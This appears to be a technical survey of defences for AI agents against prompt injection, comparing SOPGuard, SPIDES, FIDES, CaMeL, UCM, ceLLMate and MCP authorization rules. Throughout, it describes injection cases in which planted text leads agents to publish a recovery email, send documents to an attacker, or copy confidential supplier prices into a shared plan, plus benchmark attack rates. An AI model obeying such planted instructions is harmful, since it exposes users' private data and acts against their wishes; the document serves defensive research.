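SOPGuard interrupts an agent when data is about to move from one origin to another. Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026) argue in *SPIDES* that an origin is the wrong unit for this check. They say restoring the same-origin policy is neither sufficient nor necessary to protect an agent's users, and they ran SOPGuard 25 times on each of two cases to show why.

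In one case, a direct message on a social network contained planted text telling the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The address and the profile share an origin, so SOPGuard never asked for approval, and the address became public in all 25 runs. The test forced the agent to obey the planted text, so the runs show that SOPGuard has no rule against this leak, but not how often a real model would cause it.

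The other case has no attacker. The user wants to know whether a speaker on a deals site is really discounted, so the agent looks up its regular price on a shopping search engine. This requires carrying the product's name, which anyone can read, from one site to the other. SOPGuard requested approval in every run, 33 times in total.

An origin can hold a user's private settings, their public profile and messages from strangers. Zverev and colleagues' system, SPIDES, released in October 2026, labels each separately.

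### Labels and how they combine

SPIDES uses information-flow control: it labels each piece of data by who may read it and how far it is trusted, then checks the labels before each action. Dorothy Denning published a mathematical model of this idea in 1976, long before AI agents, and Rajani and colleagues recommended a similar kind of tracking for confused deputy attacks that capabilities can't prevent.

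Each piece of data has an integrity label I, which is either Trusted or Untrusted, and a reader set R, which lists everyone allowed to see it. When software derives a new piece of data z from x and y, it gives z the stricter result on both counts:

- I_z is Trusted only if I_x and I_y are both Trusted.
- R_z = R_x ∩ R_y, so only someone who could read both sources may read the result.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Priya emails Alex a preview of the quarterly sales. Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, also emails Alex. Alex asks an agent to answer both messages. Once the agent has read both, anything it writes has the reader set {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without asking Alex. If Priya had copied Marco on her email, the set would be {Alex, Marco} and the agent could reply to him without asking.

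One advantage over SOPGuard is that the labels come from outside the model, so planted text can't change them.

This approach shares a disadvantage with Trail of Bits' rules, which is that the software has to assume everything in the context influenced the model's output. After an agent reads one stranger's email, everything it writes counts as untrusted. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the extreme case "label explosion", in which every piece of data gets every label and the labels become useless.

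### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes splitting the agent in two so that the model that calls tools never reads untrusted text. A planning model receives the user's request and calls the tools, while a quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the planning model can refer to by name. For example, the planning model can tell the software to show the user an email summary without reading it.

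Planted text then can't change the plan, but it can still corrupt the data the plan uses. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The planner has the quarantined model find the address. If an attacker has edited the notes, the quarantined model may return the attacker's address, and the agent will send the document there.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, released in 2025, addresses this flaw. Willison (2025) reports in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the planner writes its plan as a short program in a restricted version of Python. A custom interpreter runs the program and tracks which values derive from which. Bob's address came from a file that an attacker may have edited, so the interpreter can require the user's approval before sending anything to an address the user doesn't already trust.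 CaMeL's designers acknowledge that someone has to write and maintain policies like this one, and that users may tire of approving actions.

In CaMeL, the plan can't depend on what the tools return. That rules out a request like "complete the tasks due today in my to-do app", because the agent can't know the steps until it reads the list. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a more flexible system developed at Microsoft. FIDES hides data only if revealing it would make the context's labels stricter. The planner may open a hidden variable, but the context then takes on that variable's labels, which limits what the agent can do next. The planner can also get a yes-or-no answer from the quarantined model. An attacker can influence only one bit through such an answer, so a policy may accept it where it would reject free text.

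Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks. FIDES stopped every attack when its policies were switched on. With them off, some attacks succeeded against every design tested, including FIDES, so hiding text isn't enough without a check on actions.

The guarantee covers data that the agent passes along directly, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent books a specialist only when a test result is positive, anyone who sees the booking learns the result. Costa and colleagues considered a stricter rule impractical because it would forbid almost any visible action after the agent had accessed private data.

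*Ghost in the Agent* (2026) compared FIDES with a new tracker that the paper introduces. FIDES missed 23 of 40 cases in which data influenced an action only indirectly, and wrongly flagged 94 of 140 cases in which nothing had leaked. Most of the misses are of a kind that FIDES's designers had said to expect. The false alarms are a bigger practical problem because each could lead to an unnecessary request for approval. The new tracker missed three of the 40 cases and wrongly flagged one of the 140, but its designers also chose the tests.

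### A shop page with a review and a saved card

FIDES assumes that each tool has a known effect, such as sending an email, and that the tool's results arrive with labels. Neither assumption holds in a browser, because a click may open a menu or delete an account, and the browser can identify a page's origin but not which parts strangers wrote.

SPIDES gets the missing labels from website operators. The user lists the sites whose operators they trust, and those operators label the elements of their pages. SPIDES treats everything on other sites as untrusted and public because it assumes the user has accounts only on listed sites.

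Zverev and colleagues illustrate this with a page from a shop that sells earphones.

| Part of the page | Integrity | Readers | What the planner sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product name and price, £79.00 | Trusted | Public | The text itself |
| Customer review with planted instructions | Untrusted | Public | A placeholder |
| Saved card ending in 4471 | Trusted | The user and the shop | A placeholder |

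The context starts with the label (Trusted, Public). SPIDES hides the review because revealing it would make the context untrusted, and it hides the card because revealing it would limit who can read the context. If the planner reveals the card, the context's label becomes (Trusted, {user, shop}) and the review stays hidden. The context's label can only get stricter during the task.

Before each action, SPIDES applies one or both of two policies. I_ctx and R_ctx are the context's labels, R_arg is the set of readers allowed to see every hidden value the agent inserts, and o is the origin the action targets.

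- **Trusted action, P_T:** nothing untrusted may have influenced the action. It holds if I_ctx is Trusted and every inserted value is Trusted.
- **Permitted flow, P_F:** the data may go only to a site allowed to read it. It holds if o ∈ R_ctx ∩ R_arg.

Clicking, submitting a form or opening a page on a listed site requires P_T, because the action may use the user's account. Typing without submitting, like clicking or submitting a form on an unlisted site, requires only P_T ∨ P_F, meaning that either policy is enough. If an action fails its test, SPIDES asks the user. It always blocks tools that run code.

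Applying these rules to the shop page gives the results below, assuming the agent writes its own text and doesn't insert hidden values.

| What the planner has opened | Context label | Type into the shop's page | Click "buy" in the shop | Type into another site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (Trusted, Public) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| The card | (Trusted, {user, shop}) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
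| The review | (Untrusted, Public) | Allowed | Ask the user | Allowed |
| Both | (Untrusted, {user, shop}) | Allowed | Ask the user | Ask the user |

An agent that has opened only the card may type the number into any other site. SPIDES permits this because no attacker could have influenced the decision, so it assumes the user wants the transfer. Security researchers call this robust declassification. It spares users many approvals but does not protect them if the agent makes a mistake. A stricter system could require both policies for any action that sends data out, but it would interrupt the user more often.

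### Hiding text without tracking it

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler design, UCM, which hides untrusted text from the agent but doesn't label what comes out of quarantine. It replaces reviews, comments and similar content with placeholders. When the agent needs something from the hidden text, a quarantined model can answer only with a number, a date, yes or no, or a choice from a fixed list, so the answer can't carry an instruction to visit a malicious site.

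On ten websites that Nikolić and colleagues built, agents with UCM completed about as many tasks as agents without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, perhaps because UCM hid irrelevant text from the agent. When a question needs a free-text answer, such as what feature a bug report is requesting, UCM can ask the user to approve the text before the agent sees it.

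A restricted answer can still be false. If an agent has to pick the critical bug report from a list, an attacker can write one that makes the quarantined model answer "yes" for the wrong report. The agent then acts on the attacker's choice without having read the attacker's text. Nikolić and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest further policies for sensitive actions. UCM also doesn't track private data, so it has no rule against sending a card number to the wrong site.

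### Tests on 28 connected websites

To compare these defences, Zverev and colleagues built MicroNet, a closed network of 28 websites with 470 pages, including a shop, a social network and a search engine. Every element has a correct label. The benchmark has 56 ordinary tasks, 22 of which require data to move between origins, and 56 attacks. Half the attacks are meant to leak private data, and half are meant to make the agent do something harmful with the user's account. The attacks come from hostile websites, users' posts on trusted sites, and third-party frames such as advertisements.

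The researchers ran every test five times with each of five models: the Sol and Terra versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. The ranges below run from the lowest model average to the highest. Some combine results that the study lists separately for different kinds of attack or task.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Approvals per completed task |
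|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5–95.7% | 58.2–91.1% | None |
| SOPGuard | 53.2–73.2% | 58.2–93.2% | 0.22 |
| UCM | 4.6–6.8% | 42.9–67.5% | None |
| SPIDES | 0% | 67.1–86.1% | 1.84 |

The attack rates in effect measure how many routes a defence leaves open after the model has failed completely, and are not estimates of everyday risk. Zverev and colleagues assumed a worst-case adversary who chooses the model's output whenever untrusted text reaches it. In 50 of the 56 attacks, once the agent had read the planted instructions, the test software replaced the model's next actions with a fixed sequence that carried out the attack. The model's own resistance to planted instructions therefore made no difference in those attacks.

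That is a sensible way to test a defence meant to work with any model, but the rates depend heavily on which attacks the designers included. In MicroNet, 26 attacks stay within one origin, which SOPGuard doesn't check, and many are meant to misuse an account rather than move data. SOPGuard would have done better on a benchmark made up only of cross-site leaks, such as SOPBench, where it stopped every attempt.

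The other six attacks plant false data instead of instructions. The researchers couldn't script the results of these attacks, so they let the models respond normally. All of UCM's failures were in this group, where 43% to 63% of the attacks succeeded. An extended version of UCM that hides the quarantined model's answers from the planner stopped all 56 attacks but completed fewer tasks than SPIDES on every model.

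SPIDES's 0% also depends on an ideal user. The researchers assumed that this user refuses every request an attacker has influenced, so an attack counts as blocked whenever SPIDES asks the user for approval. SOPGuard's perfect score on SOPBench has the same limitation.

SPIDES lowered the completion rate for GPT-5.6 Terra from about 88% to 77%, but raised it for Claude Opus 5.5 from about 58% to 67%. Anthropic's safety filters had blocked some Claude runs because the agent received login details or phishing messages. SPIDES hid those from the main model and avoided some of the refusals, which partly explains the rise. It also roughly doubled the cost, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

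### How many approvals are too many

By default, SPIDES asked for about eight times as many approvals as SOPGuard. Someone who gave an agent ten such tasks a day would see about 18 requests. Frequent requests reduce the autonomy that SPIDES is meant to preserve, but SOPGuard makes fewer of them partly because it doesn't address most of the attacks that SPIDES covers.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, propose a fairer comparison, which holds the level of protection constant. Their measure, TCR@k, is the share of tasks an agent completes with at most k approvals:

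TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with k approvals or fewer) / (total number of tasks)

Zverev and colleagues added enough approval requests to SOPGuard and UCM to match SPIDES's guarantees. With up to eight approvals allowed per task, SPIDES still completed more tasks than either of them on every model.

Better planning can reduce the number of approvals further. Prudentia, an agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on top of FIDES, knows the policies and can take them into account when it plans. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, it completed 59.1% of AgentDojo tasks without any approvals, against 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that asked before every consequential action.

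Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a document instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of confirming ten steps. But a user who vouches for a malicious email approves everything in it, so a mistake here matters much more than wrongly approving a single step.

### Checking requests against a map of permitted actions

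*ceLLMate* (Meng, Feng and colleagues, 2025) restricts the browser's requests to websites rather than labelling data. It restricts requests because restricting clicks doesn't work well. In an early experiment, an agent barred from navigating directly to a site got there anyway by searching for it and clicking on the result. But pressing a button sends the site much the same request however the agent reached the button.

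The system works in three steps:

1. The website's operator publishes a map that gives each type of request a meaning, such as "view cart" or "place order", along with policies that allow, forbid or limit it.
2. A language model reads the user's task, but no web pages, and picks the smallest set of policies that will do the job. The user confirms the selection.
3. The browser blocks any request to the site that those policies don't allow.

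A user who asks an agent to buy a coffee maker for under $50 might approve viewing the cart and placing one order up to that amount. Without the one-order limit, a hijacked agent could place two orders of $49.

Meng and colleagues tested ceLLMate's blocking on GitLab, a site for storing and managing code. They wrote 12 scripts that acted as a fully hijacked agent would, for example by deleting a project or stealing access keys. The task required only reading and writing issues, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 scripts. The language models chose exactly the right policies for at least 94% of tasks in each category. Some errors granted too little access, which only breaks the task, but others granted too much.

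All 12 attacks needed an action that the task didn't, and ceLLMate can't stop an agent from misusing an action that the task does need. An agent with permission to comment on an issue can put a secret in the comment, much as DelegateGuard's agents did during code review. Google's Agent Origin Sets have a similar gap.

The recovery-email attack shows how the two approaches could complement each other. If the user had asked the agent only to answer a message, ceLLMate should refuse to update the profile, because the task doesn't require it. If the user had asked for a profile update, ceLLMate would allow the request containing the stolen address, but SPIDES would still ask the user, because the agent had read untrusted text.

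### When the labels are wrong or missing

SPIDES, UCM and ceLLMate all rely on a website's operator for information about the site, and their guarantees depend on the operator's labels or maps being right. MicroNet doesn't test what happens when labels are wrong, since all its labels are correct.

On a trusted site, SPIDES treats an unlabelled element as trusted and public unless it sits inside a labelled one. This saves operators a lot of work, but if they forget to label a new comment box, the agent is exposed to whatever strangers write there. The list of trusted sites can be wrong too. If the user has an account on a small forum and forgets to list it, SPIDES treats their private messages there as public. Similarly, an error in a site's map can leave an agent using ceLLMate as exposed as it was without ceLLMate.

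The amount of labelling may be manageable. Nikolić and colleagues needed only 15 to 30 rules per site to mark all the untrusted content on GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit. They also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the rules from each page's structure, with the text removed so that planted instructions couldn't influence it. Its rules missed no untrusted element types on Reddit, but missed about 7% on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. Even a low error rate is a risk, because an attacker needs only one missed element that they can write in.

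Some companies have begun to provide labels, though much coarser ones. Microsoft worked with GitHub on an experimental option in GitHub's MCP server that marks content from public repositories as untrusted and content from private ones as private and trusted. An agent that has read both then can't post publicly without a check, which would have stopped the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated. The labels would be wrong if an attacker got text into a private repository, for example through a contractor's account. Chrome for Developers (2026) similarly asks websites to mark which of the tools they offer to agents return users' posts or have serious consequences. Whether operators should be responsible for this work at all is still an open question.

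Even with correct labels, SPIDES can miss leaks within one site, because its reader sets contain only the user and a list of origins. It can record that a social network may read the recovery address, but it can't record that the network's other members are barred from reading it. In the recovery-email attack, P_F let the agent type the address into the public profile. SPIDES stopped the leak only at the next step, when the agent had to click "Save changes" and P_T failed. Zverev and colleagues assume that typing has no serious effect until the user submits something, but many online documents save and share text as the user types it. On such a page, other people could see the address before the agent clicked anything.

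So SPIDES rejects the origin as the unit for trust but still uses it for privacy. FIDES and Microsoft's email example use sets of people instead, so they can distinguish Priya from Marco on the same mail server. A browser agent could do the same if each website specified who could see the contents of each text box. Operators would then have to label the places where an agent can write as well as the text it reads, and update the labels whenever a user changed a privacy setting.

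## Who should restore the isolation: protocols, applications, websites or models

SPIDES and ceLLMate leave much of the work of restoring isolation to website operators. Other researchers and companies would restore it in the protocols that connect agents to services, in the application that runs the agent, or in the model. The information available about what an agent is doing differs in each of these places.

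Suppose an employee asks an agent to read the week's emails about a product launch and update the launch plan, a shared document that an outside agency can also read. One email contains the prices the company pays its suppliers, which the agency shouldn't learn. In another, a stranger has planted an instruction for the agent to add those prices to the plan. The employee is allowed to read both emails and edit the plan, and the agent needs access to the mailbox and the plan to do its job. Removing permissions that the task doesn't need therefore wouldn't prevent this leak.

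### What MCP keeps apart

The main advantage of a rule in a protocol such as MCP is that it could change a great many products at once. When Model Context Protocol (2026) released the current version of MCP in July, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main development kits.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) already separates servers from each other. The host (the agent application) creates a separate client for each server. Under MCP's design principles, a server should receive only the context it needs and shouldn't be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. In the launch task, the mail server doesn't receive the plan and the document server doesn't receive the inbox.

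MCP's separation of servers resembles site isolation, and an agent gets around it in the same way. The host combines what the servers return and gives it to the model. Prices can therefore pass from a mail server through the host to a document server, though the two servers never contact each other. MCP leaves the host to control such transfers.

Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, the host must get the user's explicit consent before it invokes any tool or exposes the user's data to a server, and it must not send data elsewhere without consent. A host that did this carefully would ask whether the supplier prices may go into the plan before editing it. But the specification states that MCP cannot enforce these principles at the protocol level. It also gives "must" a formal meaning only when the word is in capitals, so the consent duties, which are written in lower case, do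 not carry that meaning.

### Tokens that work for one service

The rules on access tokens do use a capitalized "MUST". They build on OAuth, a standard that lets users give an application access to an account without sharing their password. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires an application to specify which server it wants a token for, and requires a server to reject tokens meant for any other. A server that calls a second service must get a separate token for it and must not pass on the one it received.

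The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives several reasons for the ban on passing tokens through. Forwarding a token can bypass limits that the first server was supposed to apply, and the second service's logs may show the request as coming from the wrong program. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use the token at the others.

In the launch task, these rules stop a malicious mail server from using the employee's mail token to open company documents, but the agent can still move the prices because it has a proper token for each service.

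A token also has scopes, which specify what it permits, such as reading mail. Model Context Protocol recommends that applications start with few scopes and request more when an operation needs them. But an application that requests more should also keep the scopes it already had:

S_after = S_before ∪ S_requested

Authority tends to grow here, whereas in Gallo's model it can only shrink as a task proceeds. If the employee let the agent delete files last week, the token the agent uses to edit the launch plan may still permit deletion. If a server doesn't specify which scopes an operation needs, the application requests every scope the server lists, because a general-purpose application can't determine which ones are necessary.

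The July version also removed sessions from MCP, which affects tenants. A server that needs to remember something between requests can now give the model an identifier, called a handle, to send back later. Model Context Protocol recommends this partly because the model can see the handle and pass it between tools. By contrast, Baig and colleagues removed the tenant setting from their tools so that the model couldn't choose the tenant. MCP servers must not accept a handle as proof of identity, and they should check that it belongs to the user. This check stops one user from taking over another's work, but it doesn't help a user who has work open for several customers, because all the handles belong to that user and the check succeeds even if the model sends the one for the wrong customer.

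### MCP's own "confused deputy"

MCP's security guidance has a section headed "Confused Deputy Problem", but it concerns login proxies, which are MCP servers that connect many applications to one outside service and present themselves to it as a single application. Once a user has approved the proxy, the outside service may skip its consent screen the next time. An attacker can exploit this to get access for an application the user never approved. The proxy can prevent this by asking the user to approve each application separately.

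This is a confused deputy problem that resembles cross-site request forgery, since it relies on a cookie left over from an earlier approval. But it involves no language model or planted text. A company could follow all of that section's advice and still leak the supplier prices.

The other July changes to authorization are similar. For example, applications must now check which login server sent a response, so that an attacker's server can't impersonate an honest one. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, writes that the changes clarify established OAuth practice and introduce no fundamentally new concepts.

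### Whose wish the agent is carrying out

OAuth can also record delegation. In a process called token exchange, an agent swaps a user's token for one showing that the agent acts on the user's behalf. If the agent hands work to a sub-agent, another exchange can add the sub-agent to the record. The new token then shows the service that the request came from the user, through the agent and the sub-agent.

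*Delegation Without Trust* combines this with narrower permissions at each exchange and tokens that work only for the program that received them, so a thief can't use them elsewhere. The paper tests a small broker that enforces these rules in 2,000 simulated cases. A compromised sub-agent could perform all 8,100 actions in the simulated system with an ordinary shared token, but an average of only 1.5 with the broker. The check took about 2.6 microseconds. Both authors work for VotalAI, which sells a product based on the same principles, but the result follows fairly directly from the design, since the broker refuses whatever the token doesn't cover.

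The paper rates MCP's July authorization rules as still vulnerable to confused deputies. The rules don't narrow permissions when one agent delegates to another, or record the delegation. Adding both would make MCP safer, particularly when agents hand work to each other. It wouldn't protect the supplier prices, because even the narrowest token that allows the launch task must let the agent read those emails and edit that plan.

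Surapani and colleagues explain why by separating two chains. One records who gave authority to whom, and the other records where information came from and where it can go. In the launch task, authority passes from the employee to the agent to the document service, and every step is valid. The instruction to add the prices passes from a stranger's email into the agent's context and then into the edit. The credential records only the first chain, so it can prove that the employee authorized the agent but not that the employee wanted the prices in the plan. Surapani and colleagues argue that the system should check both chains before each tool call.

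### Agent identity standards in late 2026

Standards bodies have so far concentrated on the chain of authority. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper for a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Shaping the future of AI security*, says the project aims to produce a practical guide for businesses, built with technology already on the market. NIST also asked for comments on controls against prompt injection.

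The paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November, the description of a conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), still listed the demonstration project as "planned". NIST (2026) finalized guidelines in September on protecting access tokens from misuse, and it has begun a series of articles on agent identity, including *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). In an earlier article in August, NIST wrote that many of the problems it discussed had troubled identity systems for decades. That is true of stolen and overly broad credentials, but less true of an agent that follows instructions in the emails it reads.

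The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards, has several competing drafts, and a single agreed standard doesn't look close. Flanagan (2026), in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?*, surveyed the drafts after the IETF's latest meeting and found two independent proposals, both named AAuth. Dick Hardt's version now feeds into work at the OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards. The version by Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White would extend OAuth. A third effort, the AI Identity Management System, belongs to an IETF working group on software identity.

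In listing what such a system needs, Flanagan separates the agent's mission from its identity. The mission is what the agent is trying to do, for whom and within what limits. Services that received a record of the mission could reject actions that plainly don't belong to it, such as sharing a folder during the launch task. But "update the launch plan from this week's mail" covers an edit that adds the prices as well as one that adds a date. To distinguish the two, the record would have to specify which facts may go into the plan, and the employee asked the agent to read the mail partly to avoid working that out.

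### The application that runs the agent

The host has the employee's request, both emails and the proposed edit, and no service has all of these. Ordinary code in the host can therefore check where the text came from before the edit leaves the computer, as SOPGuard and SPIDES do.

MCP's maintainers favour this position for data flows. In a March article on tool descriptions, Model Context Protocol (2026) used Willison's term "lethal trifecta" for an agent that can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content and can communicate with outsiders. Users often combine tools from several servers, so the maintainers treat risk as a property of the whole session. For example, whether an email search tool is safe depends on the other tools the agent has.

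MCP lets servers attach hints to their tools, such as whether a tool only reads data or interacts with the outside world. A host could use these hints to detect that a session has mixed private mail with a document that outsiders can read, and ask for approval more often. But the hints can be false, so hosts must rely only on those from servers they already trust. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 tools in public MCP repositories by February 2026, far more than any host's developers could vet by hand. MCP's maintainers advise developers to use sandboxes and network controls wherever they need a guarantee.

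Roesner and Kohlbrenner also want the protection in the architecture around the model. They point out that when browser makers moved embedded frames into separate processes, even the command that searches for a word on a page had to change so that it wouldn't leak data between processes. Agents may need similar changes, with clearly defined interfaces that specify what information a page can pass to the agent and what the agent can do to the page. They also call for these interfaces to be standard across products.

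Their paper credits an earlier one, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025), with identifying the threat to the same-origin policy at a high level. Christodorescu and colleagues argue that security depends on the whole system and that hardening a model is useful but often not enough. They see no reason to count on a model always behaving well, when decades of experience have taught security engineers not to count on software to do so.

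Each product currently restricts its agent differently, as Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests showed. Anthropic also blocks Claude for Chrome entirely from some sensitive sites, such as banks. The operator of a document service can't know which rules the next agent will follow. Browsers also applied the same-origin policy in subtly different ways, but they at least shared the policy.

Host developers also have mixed incentives. A company whose agent stops to ask for confirmation will look worse in a demonstration than one whose agent doesn't. According to Model Context Protocol, people who build autonomous agents tend to see confirmations as friction, while businesses want more information about what tools do. GitHub's MCP server has a read-only mode that would prevent many attacks, but about 17% of its users turn it on.

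In the launch task, the host can detect that the agent is about to write to a document. But even a careful host can't detect that the agency can read that document unless the document service reports it.

### Websites and services

The document service records who can read the plan, and the mail service records which messages came from outside the company. Both can also enforce their rules whatever the agent tries to do, which is why Baig and colleagues put their tenant filter in the database. A company that serves many different agents might reasonably prefer to enforce a limit on its own servers rather than trust every agent's developer.

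The July version of MCP makes one such limit easier to implement. A server can now pause a tool call and return a question for the user, and the application repeats the call with the answer attached. Supabase, which hosts databases, plans to use this to ask users to confirm the cost of a new project or approve a query that would delete data. The document service could similarly tell the employee that the agency can read the plan and show the lines the agent is trying to add, where the employee would probably notice the prices.

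The host still shows the question to the employee. If it does so where a hostile extension can press the button, as Claude Desktop did in Forever Security's test, an approval doesn't prove that the employee agreed, and the service has no independent way to check who gave it.

MCP requests now also carry the tool's name in a header, outside the body. A company's gateway, a checkpoint that its traffic passes through, can therefore block a file-sharing tool without reading the rest of the request. But it can't use the header to distinguish a harmless edit to the plan from one that contains prices, because both use the same tool.

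Services can't follow data after it leaves them. The mail service sends the price email to someone allowed to read it, and the document service receives text from someone allowed to write it. Neither service can link the read to the write, even if the same company runs both, unless something carries a label from one to the other.

Website operators may also object to the amount of work. They didn't choose to have agents visit, and the agents' makers get much of the benefit. Roesner and Kohlbrenner criticize systems like ceLLMate for depending on correct policies and burdening web developers. Websites already do some similar work, though, such as telling browsers not to display their pages inside other sites. A bank or an email provider has good reason to label its pages, but a small forum has little, even though its private messages may be just as sensitive to the people who wrote them.

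### Models that resist injection

According to Roesner and Kohlbrenner, most makers of agentic browsers seem to concentrate on preventing prompt injection. Working on the model makes sense because it needs no cooperation from websites and works on pages that nobody has labelled. The model is also the only layer that deals with what the text means. A good model might detect that supplier prices don't belong in a document the agency can read, even if there were no attacker and every permission were set correctly.

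Models have become better at resisting prompt injection. In *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use* (November 2025), Anthropic reported that an attacker who adapted the planted text succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5, which it said was still a meaningful risk. Results for newer models still vary widely with the task and the planted text. Some models resisted every injection in Baig and colleagues' hotel experiment, while Atlas leaked information in most of its runs on SOPBench.

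OpenAI doesn't expect to solve prompt injection completely, and in December 2025 it compared the problem to scams and social engineering. The comparison is fair in that people also fall for scams and companies employ them anyway, but companies limit what a deceived employee can do, for example by requiring two signatures on large payments.

A low failure rate gives less protection than a boundary because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts would succeed is about 63%. Real attempts aren't independent, which could help or hurt the attacker. Text that fails against a model may keep failing, but text that works may also work against many other people who use the same model. *Delegation Without Trust* takes the strictest view, that a system is secure only if an agent that an attacker fully controls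 still can't exceed the authority it was given.

That standard is right for permissions, but it doesn't cover the whole problem, because an agent that put the prices in the plan would stay within its authority. Once the task allows both the read and the write, somebody or something has to judge the content.

### The information available to each layer

The table sets out the launch task from each position, assuming that nobody has added labels.

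| Layer | Information it has | Information it lacks | What it could stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and access tokens | Which program is asking, for whom, and with which permissions | Whether the employee or the stranger prompted the edit | A mail token used to open documents |
| Mail service | Who sent each email and who may read it | What happens to the text afterwards | Access to another person's mailbox |
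| Document service | The new text and everyone who can read the plan | Which email the text came from | Edits to other documents, or any edit the employee rejects |
| Agent host | The request, the emails and the proposed edit | Who else can read the plan | The edit, if it knew the prices were private |
| Model | The meaning of everything in its context | Any guaranteed way to separate the employee's instructions from the stranger's | The leak, on most attempts if the model is good |

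### Where the positions fit together

Most of these proposals are compatible, because one layer often has information that another lacks. The employee could start with a token that covers only this week's mail and the launch plan. The mail service could mark the stranger's message as untrusted and list who may read the price email. The document service could report that the agency can read the plan. The host could then compare the two lists of readers, find that the agency can read the plan but not the price email, and stop the edit.

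The host should make the final check. Only the host and the model have access to both the source and the destination, and the host can compare them in ordinary code that planted text can't change. The other layers still share responsibility. The host can't apply a rule about readers unless a service identifies them, and if the host's code has a bug, an overly broad token still lets an attacker do a lot.

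With a better model, this arrangement would interrupt the employee less often. If the agent opened the price email and then wanted to change a date in the plan, a strict host would have to ask the employee, because it couldn't rule out that the prices had influenced the edit. A better model would leave the irrelevant email unopened, so the host wouldn't need to ask. This is roughly how Prudentia reduced the number of approvals. The model's mistakes would mostly waste the employee's time, and the host would still block the leak.

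The parties disagree more about who should act first. Hosts can't enforce trust and sensitivity labels until services publish them, but services have little reason to publish labels that no host reads. GitHub and OpenAI have proposed a standard set of these labels for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the MCP project lists the proposal as a draft.

Until such labels are common, each host needs a default for unlabelled data. MCP's default is that a tool without hints may be destructive and may interact with external parties, although applications vary in how strictly they follow it. SPIDES treats unlabelled text on a trusted site as trusted and public. If nobody had labelled the company's mail, the first default would require approval for nearly every edit to the launch plan, and the second would let the agent add the prices without approval.
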